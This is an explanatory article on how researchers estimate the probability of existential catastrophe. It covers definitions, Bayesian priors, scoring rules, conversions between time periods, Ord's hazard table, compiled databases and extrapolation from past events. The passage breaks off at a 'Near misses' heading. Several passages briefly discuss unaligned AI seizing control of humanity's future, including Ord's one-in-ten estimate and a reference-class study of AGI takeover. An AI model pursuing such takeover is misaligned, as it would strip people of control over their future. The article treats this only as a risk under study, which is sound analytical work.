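# How the probability of existential catastrophe is estimated

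## What exactly is being estimated?

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. None has happened, but philosophers, risk analysts, forecasters and public bodies have estimated the probability of one, sometimes from a single hazard (such as an asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic) and sometimes from all hazards together. They do this mainly to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they are estimating different things under the same name.

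### Which outcome?

Most later authors start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature end of intelligent life originating on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Extinction is the first of his four classes. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because civilisation collapses and never recovers or because progress stops permanently. In the third, humanity reaches maturity, but in a hopelessly flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity without such flaws but later ruins its prospects.

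Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so even "extinction" has to mean premature extinction. She also doubts that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* matters as such. If our descendants evolve into another species, or an equally intelligent and sentient successor takes our place, that need not be a catastrophe. She also gives examples in which people survive but most of the future's value is still lost. A war or pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world.

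Collapse, the loss of most of our economic and technological capacity, is existential only if it lasts. Whether a loss counts as lasting can be hard to pin down. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown some day. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because an overthrow could still lead to that future. She thinks this is the wrong verdict and prefers to ask how far an event lowers the expected value of the future (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). By that definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

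The term "global catastrophe" is even looser. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, finds no single precise definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the death of 10% of the world's population, or around 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, 1–5% of everyone then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Several forecasting studies use a version of the second, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), has described existential catastrophe as "roughly synonymous with global catastrophe", but Bostrom clearly distinguishes the two.

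One person can therefore give very different answers without contradicting herself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster sees a 20% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. She thinks one in four such wars would bring down civilisation (5%), one in ten of those collapses would be permanent (0.5%), and one in ten of the permanent collapses would leave no survivors (0.05%). Any of these four figures could be her probability of "catastrophe", depending on what the questioner meant by the word.

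### Probability and severity

In risk analysis the usual formula multiplies the probability of an event by its severity, and it is tempting to study the two separately. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims covering 13 kinds of hazard and confined themselves to the probability half, though they warned that many of the claims left severity vague. Baum's reply, which GCRI summarises, explains why the separation fails here. "Existential" is already a statement about severity. To call a catastrophe existential is to say that its harm exceeds some minimum, and authors choose different minimums. The quantity in question is

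P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability of the initial event and P₂ is the probability that, once it happens, its severity passes the threshold. For the forecaster above P₁ is 20%. P₂ is 25% if the threshold is collapse, 2.5% if it is permanent collapse or worse, and 0.25% if it is extinction.

Estimating the two factors requires different knowledge. For nuclear war, P₁ depends on things like deterrence, accidents and political crises, while P₂ depends on harvests, disease and how well the survivors cope. A specialist in the first may know very little about the second. Nobody knows whether the death of half of humanity, or even 99%, would be enough to cause a permanent loss, so an estimate of P₂ has to include uncertainty about that threshold as well as about the damage.

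Bostrom's threshold is also partly moral. Two people might agree on every fact about a future in which humanity lives comfortably for a million years at a modest level of technology. If one sees a tragic waste of potential and the other sees a good outcome, their probabilities of existential catastrophe will differ even though their forecasts are the same. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) raised this concern about the term in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, want researchers to study the ethics of extinction separately from the analysis of extinction and global catastrophe. This advice seems sound for anyone who writes forecasting questions, since people with different values can agree on a death toll. But a question about deaths leaves out catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom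 and Greaves wanted to include.

### Period, hazard and policy

A complete estimate also gives a period. Without one, the probability of extinction is simply 100%.

An estimate specifies which hazard it covers, but a catastrophe may involve more than one. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world still recovering from nuclear war that lacks the resources to deflect an asteroid. It is unclear whether to attribute that extinction to the war or to the asteroid. An analyst who adds up separate estimates may count it twice, or miss it altogether if each specialist assumes that the rest of the world is functioning normally.

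Finally, anyone giving an estimate should state what they assume about humanity's response to the risk. Beard and colleagues generally read published figures as "business as usual" estimates, which assume people will keep reducing the risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this assumption overstates the danger because it leaves out future technology and better governance, though they add that economic growth may also make global systems more fragile. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), by contrast, already allow for humanity recognizing the danger and responding to it. So a business-as-usual estimate of 10% and an all-things-considered estimate of 5% may come from people who agree about the risk. Publishing a frightening estimate can also change the risk if it leads governments to act.

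### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Probability has two common meanings. On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often something happens over many trials. If asteroids of a given size have struck Earth about once every million years, the chance of a strike in the next century is about one in ten thousand. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a credence, or a person's degree of belief. A person starts with a prior (the credence held before looking at the evidence) and revises it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

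An unprecedented event has no frequency, so mostly only the second meaning applies. Bostrom uses an idealised version, the credence that a perfectly reasonable observer would hold on the evidence available now. He compares the situation to standing outside a cave without knowing whether there is a lion in it. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in.

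When evidence is scarce, an estimate depends heavily on the prior. Two people might begin with credences of 1% and 20% that some new technology is lethal. After seeing one piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the technology is lethal as if it isn't, they would move to about 3% and 43%. After ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, both would be above 99%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Nobody gets that much evidence about human extinction. Beard and colleagues therefore consider priors disproportionately important in this field, whereas in most science their influence fades as evidence accumulates.

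Even estimates for well-studied hazards depend partly on belief. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the probability is one in ten thousand. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from a judgement about how likely the analysis is to be wrong and how high the risk would be if it were.

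### Calibration and the Brier score

Even if a probability is only a belief, one person's probabilities can be better than another's, partly because they are better calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%. Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster skilled. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet.

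A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The best-known rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, and lower is better. Say a forecaster privately believes that a coup has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, she expects a score of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09. Reporting 0% to look confident gives her an expected 0.10, and reporting 30% to look alarmed gives her 0.13. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects

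p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper: a forecaster does best by reporting what she actually believes.

Scoring forecasts this way works poorly for existential catastrophe, both because nobody would be left to do the scoring after an extinction and because the Brier score barely changes with errors among small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, her tenfold exaggeration worsens her expected score by only 0.00008. Over a few hundred questions, luck would hide that difference. A good Brier record on elections and wars is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell one in a hundred from one in a thousand, which is the distinction that matters for many hazards.

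### From one year to a century

Some authors give annual risks and others give risks per century. If each year carries the same probability p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. This is less than 10% because a catastrophe can happen in a given year only if humanity has survived until then. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) used 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility that humanity does not survive, and readers who might have accepted the annual figure were startled by a risk of nearly one in ten over a century. A risk P over n years can be converted to an annual risk p with p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), so a 20% risk per century corresponds to about 0.22% a year.

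Such conversions can change what a figure means. In 2016 Fergus Simpson put "global catastrophic risk" at 0.2% a year. Beard and colleagues report his result as a 20% probability that we will not survive the next century. An annual risk of 0.2% compounds to about 18% over a century, so the number is close, but the event has changed from a global catastrophe to extinction. A reader of their version can't tell whether Simpson meant extinction.

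The constant rate is also an assumption, plausible for asteroids but much less so for anything that depends on politics or technology. If the risk were 1% a year for ten years, while some new weapon was poorly controlled, and zero afterwards, the total for the century would be 9.6%, almost the same as for a steady 0.1% a year. But the first decade would be nearly ten times as dangerous, and a civilisation that survived it would be safe. Uncertainty about the rate also changes the long-run risk. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% has an average estimate of 0.1%, but her estimate over a thousand years is 43%, compared with 63% for a known rate of 0.1%. Each century humanity survives is some evidence that the annual risk is zero.

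### Where the numbers come from

Beard and colleagues sort the methods into four families. Analytical arguments rest on general premises and use little evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our position in its history. Models extrapolate from past events, split a catastrophe into steps (using branching diagrams such as fault trees and Bayesian networks), or adapt large scientific simulations, such as those of the climate. Subjective methods use one person's opinion or the average of many. Structured methods also rely on opinion, but they give better judges more weight, have experts exchange reasons and revise their answers, or let people trade on the outcome in a prediction market.

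They then rated ten methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the available evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication. An asterisk marks a rating they were less sure of.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
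|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
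| Weighted aggregation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation (structured discussion among experts) | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Every method rates low or worse on at least one of the four criteria. This reflects a pattern Baum noticed, that methods that give better results tend to be harder to use. The ratings are informal judgements, and nobody has checked them against outcomes. The high ratings for Bayesian networks reflect their potential, since Beard and colleagues found no direct application of them to existential risk.

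About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on someone's judgement without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. For asteroids and volcanoes, researchers could extrapolate from historical records. The choice of method seemed to depend on the hazard, so ranking hazards by their published probabilities means comparing geological records with personal opinions.

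## What figures have been published, and can they be compared?

Writers on existential risk often cite the same few estimates of the total risk from all hazards, some of which were published with almost no reasoning.

### Early figures for the total

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie described humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries as "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists this as a risk of at least 30% over 500 years. According to Beard and colleagues, Leslie used the doomsday argument to set his prior, then revised it in light of other evidence.

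The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave our present civilisation odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving to the end of the century. Civilisation could end without humanity going extinct, so this is not an estimate of extinction, and it may not be one of existential catastrophe either. Rees offered the figure as a scientist's warning, and Beard and colleagues count it among opinions given without clear reasoning.

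In a 2002 paper, Bostrom put the probability that an "existential disaster will do us in" at 25% or more. He seems to have started from a prior based on analytical arguments and adjusted it to what he called the balance of evidence. He gave no time period, so nobody can convert his figure to a risk per year or per century.

The Stern Review used its figure of 0.1% a year to discount the welfare of future generations. Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. Stern's team held that later generations matter as much as we do, so almost the only reason to discount their welfare was that they might never exist. At 0.1% a year, welfare five centuries from now keeps about 61% of its weight. Aird leaves the number out of his database because Stern did not mean it as an estimate, while Beard and colleagues include it. If we treat it as an estimate, it implies a 39% chance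 of extinction within 500 years, which is higher than Leslie's 30%, even though the annual figure looks much smaller.

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) estimated probabilities hazard by hazard in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They estimated the probability of an "infinite impact", in which civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or all human life ends. They also estimated the probability of reaching an "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to set off a collapse that might later become an infinite impact. Excluding artificial intelligence, for which they gave 0–10% on both scales, their highest threshold figure is 5% and their highest impact figure is 0.1%.

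All these figures cover 100 years except those for extreme climate change, which cover 200. Pamlin and Armstrong assembled them from existing estimates and called them "placeholder estimates", hoping others would improve them. They held two workshops with experts to choose which hazards to include, not to estimate probabilities. Beard and colleagues complain that the report has no transparent method for arriving at its probabilities.

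Pamlin and Armstrong gave no total, and a reader can't get one by adding up the rows. They left out hazards that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts, and they gave no figure for bad global governance or the collapse of the global system.

### Toby Ord's table

*The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, contains the most complete set of estimates from one person. Ord estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from each source in the 100 years to about 2120.

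| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
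| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. Ord puts natural pandemics under this heading because air travel and other changes in society affect how they arise and spread. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" includes permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

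The one in six therefore covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes, so it is not the probability that everyone dies. The rows add up to about 19%, or combine to just under 18% if the hazards are independent, while one in six is 16.7%. The difference hardly matters because Ord rounded so roughly. More than half of the total comes from artificial intelligence, and most of the rest from engineered pandemics and two catch-all categories.

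Ord's method varied with the hazard. For natural hazards, he started from how often they had happened and adjusted for what we know about the coming century. For hazards without a record, he used judgement, sometimes in two steps. Aird quotes an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, in which Ord described the two steps for artificial intelligence. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that we would then fail to stay in charge of our future, which multiply to 10%. He said the 50% was in line with the views of AI experts and the public. He based the 20% mostly on the fact that researchers were finding it extremely difficult to align such systems with human values.

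For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which gives 0.1%. He had expected a higher figure when he began the book. He later explained that he settled on a low one partly because scientists knew of no way that a war with the arsenals of the time would cause extinction.

The table has no row for tension or war between great powers because most of their contribution to the risk comes through the other rows, for example by making a weapons programme more likely or cooperation on a new technology harder. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other over the period. That is roughly 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war.

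Ord's figures are his best guess at what will actually happen, so they allow for humanity's response to the risks. He compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected us to remove before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, the comparison implies a business-as-usual risk of about one in three. Quoting his figure of one in six as the risk if humanity does nothing is therefore a mistake.

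He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The factor of three probably comes from rounding. A commenter on Aird's review of the table pointed out that a number rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can be off by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. The total would be about 47% if every row were three times too low, and about 6% if every row were three times too high.

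Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), found even this range surprisingly narrow. He thought it reasonable to be unsure of the order of magnitude for risks with little evidence. He also couldn't tell what the row for unaligned AI covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow transfer of power to machines and deliberate misuse by people. The one in ten might include all three, or only the first, with the others either negligible or not estimated. The others would have to be very small to count as negligible, since the table includes a risk of one in a billion.

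Pamlin and Armstrong's infinite impact is close to Ord's existential catastrophe, apart from dystopias, so some of their estimates can be compared with his. They almost agree on asteroids, at 0.00013% and 0.0001% respectively. Ord's figure is 20 times theirs for nuclear war and more than 300 times theirs for supervolcanoes, even though supervolcanoes have a geological record. For climate change, his figure is 10 times theirs as printed, or about 20 times if their 200-year estimate is scaled to 100 years.

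Ord returned to his figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The first change is partly the result of human action, while the second corrects an earlier overestimate of the danger.

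He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. For pandemics and artificial intelligence, he saw large changes in both directions. Covid had exposed weak institutions but also shown that vaccines could be ready within a year. Competition between AI companies had become fiercer, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

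He gave no new numbers, explaining that most of the old ones were rounded to a factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much. His reasoning is consistent, but it means the table is too coarse to show the effect of a war in Europe and the prospect of a new arms race.

### The compilations

Beard and colleagues published the 67 claims they reviewed in an appendix, which gives the method and evidence behind each claim and assesses how well its authors used them. They included claims about events that might or might not cause an existential catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact of a given size. They left out numbers meant only as illustrations and models that don't give an overall probability. The appendix also does not include Ord's table, which was published in the same year.

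Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, took many of his entries from that appendix and added Ord's figures and others from podcasts, blog posts and interviews. His main sheet covers existential catastrophe, extinction and losses of the future's expected value. A second sheet holds conditional estimates, such as Ord's 2% for what follows a nuclear war, and a third holds a few estimates of lesser disasters. He gives much less context than Beard and colleagues do. One column records whether he had properly read the source, and he entered "No" for Leslie, Rees, Bostrom, and Pamlin and Armstrong.

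The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge presents the appendix as an original database and Aird's spreadsheet as its expanded version. The original focused on hazards, while the conditional estimates in the expanded version also cover vulnerability and exposure, which help determine how much harm a hazard does. CSER advises researchers not to combine estimates without checking how they interact, and not to repeat them as facts.

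### One comparison worked through

Leslie's 30%, Rees's 50% and Ord's 16.7% make a good test. As printed, the highest is three times the lowest.

The estimates cover different periods, so they first need to be converted to the same one. If the risk is constant, Leslie's 70% chance of surviving five centuries means a chance of 0.7^(1/5), or 93.1%, of surviving each one, so his risk per century is 6.9%. Rees's 50% covers 97 years, which becomes 1 − 0.5^(100/97), or 51.1%, over a full century. Ord's figure already covers 100 years. After conversion, the highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest. The gap is wider than before because Leslie's 30% risk was spread over five centuries.

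Next, all three figures need to refer to existential catastrophe. Leslie's has to go up because extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, and Rees's has to go down because humanity might recover from the end of our present civilisation. Neither supplied the numbers needed for this step. If we assume, purely for illustration, that extinction accounts for half of all existential catastrophes and that one in five losses of civilisation is permanent, Leslie's figure becomes 13.8% and Rees's 10.2%, which removes most of the disagreement.

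But Ord thought that only 2% of full-scale nuclear wars would end humanity's potential. If the same were true of the disasters Rees had in mind, his figure would fall to 1%, a sixteenth of Ord's.

| | As published | Over 100 years | Existential catastrophe, if 20% of losses are permanent | Existential catastrophe, if 2% are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 30% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
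| Rees | 50% | 51.1% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Ord | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Highest divided by lowest | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 16 |

Rees is the most optimistic of the three in both of the last two columns, although he sounds the most pessimistic. He and Ord would agree if about a third of the losses Rees counts were permanent. The actual gap between their estimates depends on the chance of recovery, which Rees's figure does not specify.

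The table is also based on a constant rate. If Leslie had expected all the danger to fall in the first of his five centuries, his figure for that century would be 30% instead of 6.9%. Ord also allowed for humanity's response, but the other two may not have. His figure for comparison with a business-as-usual estimate might be closer to one in three.

Some estimates still differ after conversion. Aird also lists one from Ord's fellow philosopher William MacAskill, who put existential risk in the 21st century at 1%. Ord's estimate covers the same kind of outcome over nearly the same period. Converting MacAskill's figure from the remaining 80 years of the century to 100 years raises it only to about 1.25%. Ord's figure is still about 13 times higher, so the two seem to disagree about how large the risk is.

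### How collections mislead

The unknown person who added conversion formulas to Aird's spreadsheet also averaged the results. Eight of the totals could be converted to a risk per century, and their mean is 18.2% and their median 17.6%. Both are close to Ord's one in six, but they don't confirm it, because an average across different events isn't the probability of any one of them. Four of the eight figures concern extinction, two concern existential catastrophe, Rees's concerns our present civilisation, and Simpson's concerns global catastrophe. Without Rees's figure, the mean falls to 13.5%.

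The eight figures are not independent either. Leslie, Simpson and Willard Wells all drew on the doomsday argument, so a mistake in it would affect three of the eight. Many of the people in the database had also seen each other's numbers or talked at length, as Aird warns on its front page. If a later estimate is close to Ord's, its author may have reached it independently or may have started from his.

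Figures cited together sometimes come from the same source. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) cites three estimates: 1 in 6, 1 in 2 for the collapse of civilisation, and nearly 1 in 5 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The first two match Ord's and Rees's figures. The third matches the 19% median from an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom took at a 2008 conference and published through the institute, which was not the institute's own estimate. Ord also worked at the institute, so two of the figures come from the same small circle, and the 1 in 2 figure is about a different event. A reader would naturally take the three for separate authorities who roughly agree.

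Collections of estimates also often give weaker sources the same weight as stronger ones, according to Aird's slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*. His own database includes a 10% estimate from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said of his numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." It also includes a 0.05% estimate from James Fodor, who mainly wanted to show how far he disagreed with Ord and asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously. In a spreadsheet, both look the same as estimates that took years of work. The adapted copy has a column of quality weights, but the mean ignores it. Applying those weights would give the 2008 survey more than half of the total weight.

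The slides also criticise using only arithmetic means. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the largest almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean. For supervolcanoes, the arithmetic mean of Ord's 0.01% and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.00003% is about 0.005%, which is half of Ord's figure and would barely change if theirs were zero. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 0.00055%, roughly a ninth of that. Neither mean is obviously right, so reporting only one hides from the reader how much the result depends on the choice.

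Copying introduces errors as well. Aird's spreadsheet lists 0.5% as Pamlin and Armstrong's probability of an infinite impact from ecological catastrophe. Their own summary shows 0.5% on the scale for the infinite threshold, not the one for infinite impact, so somebody seems to have mixed up the two. The spreadsheet also lists the period for their climate figure as 100 years instead of 200.

Finally, people keep citing old estimates. Beard and colleagues found that researchers in the field still repeated weak or even discredited estimates when better ones existed. For example, researchers still widely cite a 1990 figure for supervolcanic eruptions, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Aird last updated his live database in May 2023, and copies of the 2020 version lack everything since, including the large forecasting tournament of 2022. Even a careful estimate of the risk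 by a fixed date implies a higher annual risk when someone repeats it years later. Rees's 50% by 2100 implied an annual risk of about 0.71% when he published it in 2003. Repeated in 2026, it implies about 0.93%, because only 74 years remain.

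## What can past events and statistics tell us?

Geologists can estimate how often large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions occur by counting the craters and ash layers they leave. But no record includes a human extinction, and for many hazards the record includes nothing close to one. Researchers can estimate a probability from such records in several ways, all of which depend on assumptions that they can't confirm from the records themselves.

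### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the years from 1946 to 2025 make up a record of 80 years and no events. The base rate (how often something has happened in the past) is zero, which hardly anyone would accept as the risk. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way around this problem. After S successes in T trials, his rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at

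(S + 1) / (T + 2).

With no wars in 80 years, the chance of one next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

The rule follows from assuming that every year carries the same unknown probability of war and that, at the start, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each peaceful year makes the high values less likely. After 80 peaceful years, the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is, is 1/82. Adding one imaginary year of war and one of peace to the record gives the same result, one year of war in 82.

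Her estimate of 1/82 for next year implies a risk of about 55% over the next century. Because 1/82 is an average over rates she is unsure about, each peaceful year lowers her estimate, to 1/83 after the first, 1/84 after the second, and so on. The chance of a century of peace is therefore 81/82 × 82/83 × … × 180/181, which simplifies to 81/181, or about 45%. Compounding 1/82 over 100 years would treat it as a known rate and give a higher risk of 1 − (81/82)¹⁰⁰, or about 71%. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* suspected that many published long-range estimates are short-range ones projected forward. If so, they are probably too high for the same reason.

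Even the 55% depends heavily on where the forecaster started. Before seeing any data, she gave war a 50% chance in the first year and a 99% chance within 80 years. The answer can also depend on what counts as a trial, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. In their example, two seismologists have seen no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to make the trials ever shorter. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is then

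1 / (1 + t/T),

whatever the unit of time. For nuclear war this gives a risk of 55.6% over a century, so the correction makes almost no difference here.

Changing the prior makes more difference. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It amounts to adding an imaginary half-year of war and half-year of peace to the record, so the risk for next year becomes 0.5/81, or 1/162. That is about half of Laplace's figure, and the risk over a century falls to about 33%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues for a lower starting probability, because a rule that gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first period will usually overestimate the event's probability.

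### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, and choosing it usually matters more than choosing the formula. For example, there has been no nuclear war in 80 years, so there has also been none that killed a billion people and none that killed everyone. Laplace's rule gives each of these three events a 1/82 chance of happening in the next year, but their chances could be equal only if every nuclear war were certain to kill everyone. To estimate them separately, a forecaster needs other cases, such as conventional wars or famines, and has to judge how similar they are to nuclear war.

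In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial intelligence causes human extinction by 2070. His priors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. When he compared AI with other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae, the highest probability in the class was 0.056%. When he compared it with the arrival of a newly intelligent species, 67% of the existing species died out by one of his measures. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic.

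Critics complain that this kind of forecasting becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must accept to get a high or low estimate. That seems right, but the estimates still differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which matters far more than a choice of prior that halves the answer.

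### From small disasters to large ones

If smaller disasters of the same kind have occurred, researchers can extrapolate from them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) did this for biological weapons. Earlier studies had found that casualties from terrorism and war follow a power law, under which each tenfold increase in the number of victims cuts the probability by the same factor. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but still likely enough to account for most of the expected deaths.

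Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the extinction risk from biological and chemical terrorism by assuming that the probability of an attack killing more than x people is x^(−0.5). Under this assumption, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely, and the probability that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 0.000014. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 0.014% per century.

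Their calculation for war works the same way, with an exponent of 0.41 and a new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of the worst wars, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. That gives a probability of extinction of about 5 in 10 million a year.

The tail is the least supported part of any such curve, because hardly any of the data come from there. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and it killed five people. An attack that killed 5 billion would be a billion times as deadly. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent is 0.4 instead of 0.5, attacks that kill more than 1,000 people are twice as likely, a difference that a few decades of data could easily fail to show. Attacks that kill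 more than 5 billion are nine times as likely. If the exponent is 0.6, attacks of that size are one-ninth as likely as they are at 0.5.

The type of curve can matter even more. Beard and colleagues mention a model of influenza pandemics that uses an exponential distribution, under which each additional million deaths cuts the probability of an outbreak at least that deadly by the same factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that one outbreak in ten kills more than a million people. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, about one in 32 kills more than 10 million, compared with one in 10 billion under an exponential distribution. Both curves give the same probability at a million deaths, so nobody could tell which was right without seeing some larger outbreaks.

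The past may also be a poor guide to the future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 cases of actual or possible biological warfare by states in 85 years, or about 20% a year. They halved this to 10% because most cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention and many happened during great-power wars, which are infrequent. Future technology could raise the risk by putting advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie left this possibility out and described their models as conservative. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 200 times their figure for terrorism, presumably in large part because he included this possibility.

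Extrapolations for war disagree even more. *Can a war cause human extinction?* puts the probability of a war that causes extinction at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about one in 16 trillion. Without the restriction to biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation gives about 5 in a million a year, some 80 million times as high. A commenter objected that only enormously strong evidence could shift a prior as low as one in 16 trillion. Someone who accepted that prior could see nuclear powers mobilise against each other and still barely raise her estimate.

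Natural hazards have longer records, but specialists still disagree. According to Beard and colleagues, interpreting the geological record is partly speculative, so volcanologists can dispute the 1990 figure for supervolcanic eruptions. Estimates for geomagnetic storms vary even more. In 2012, Riley and Love each estimated how often to expect a storm like the Carrington event, the famous solar storm of 1859. After comparing the results, Love concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

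### Near misses

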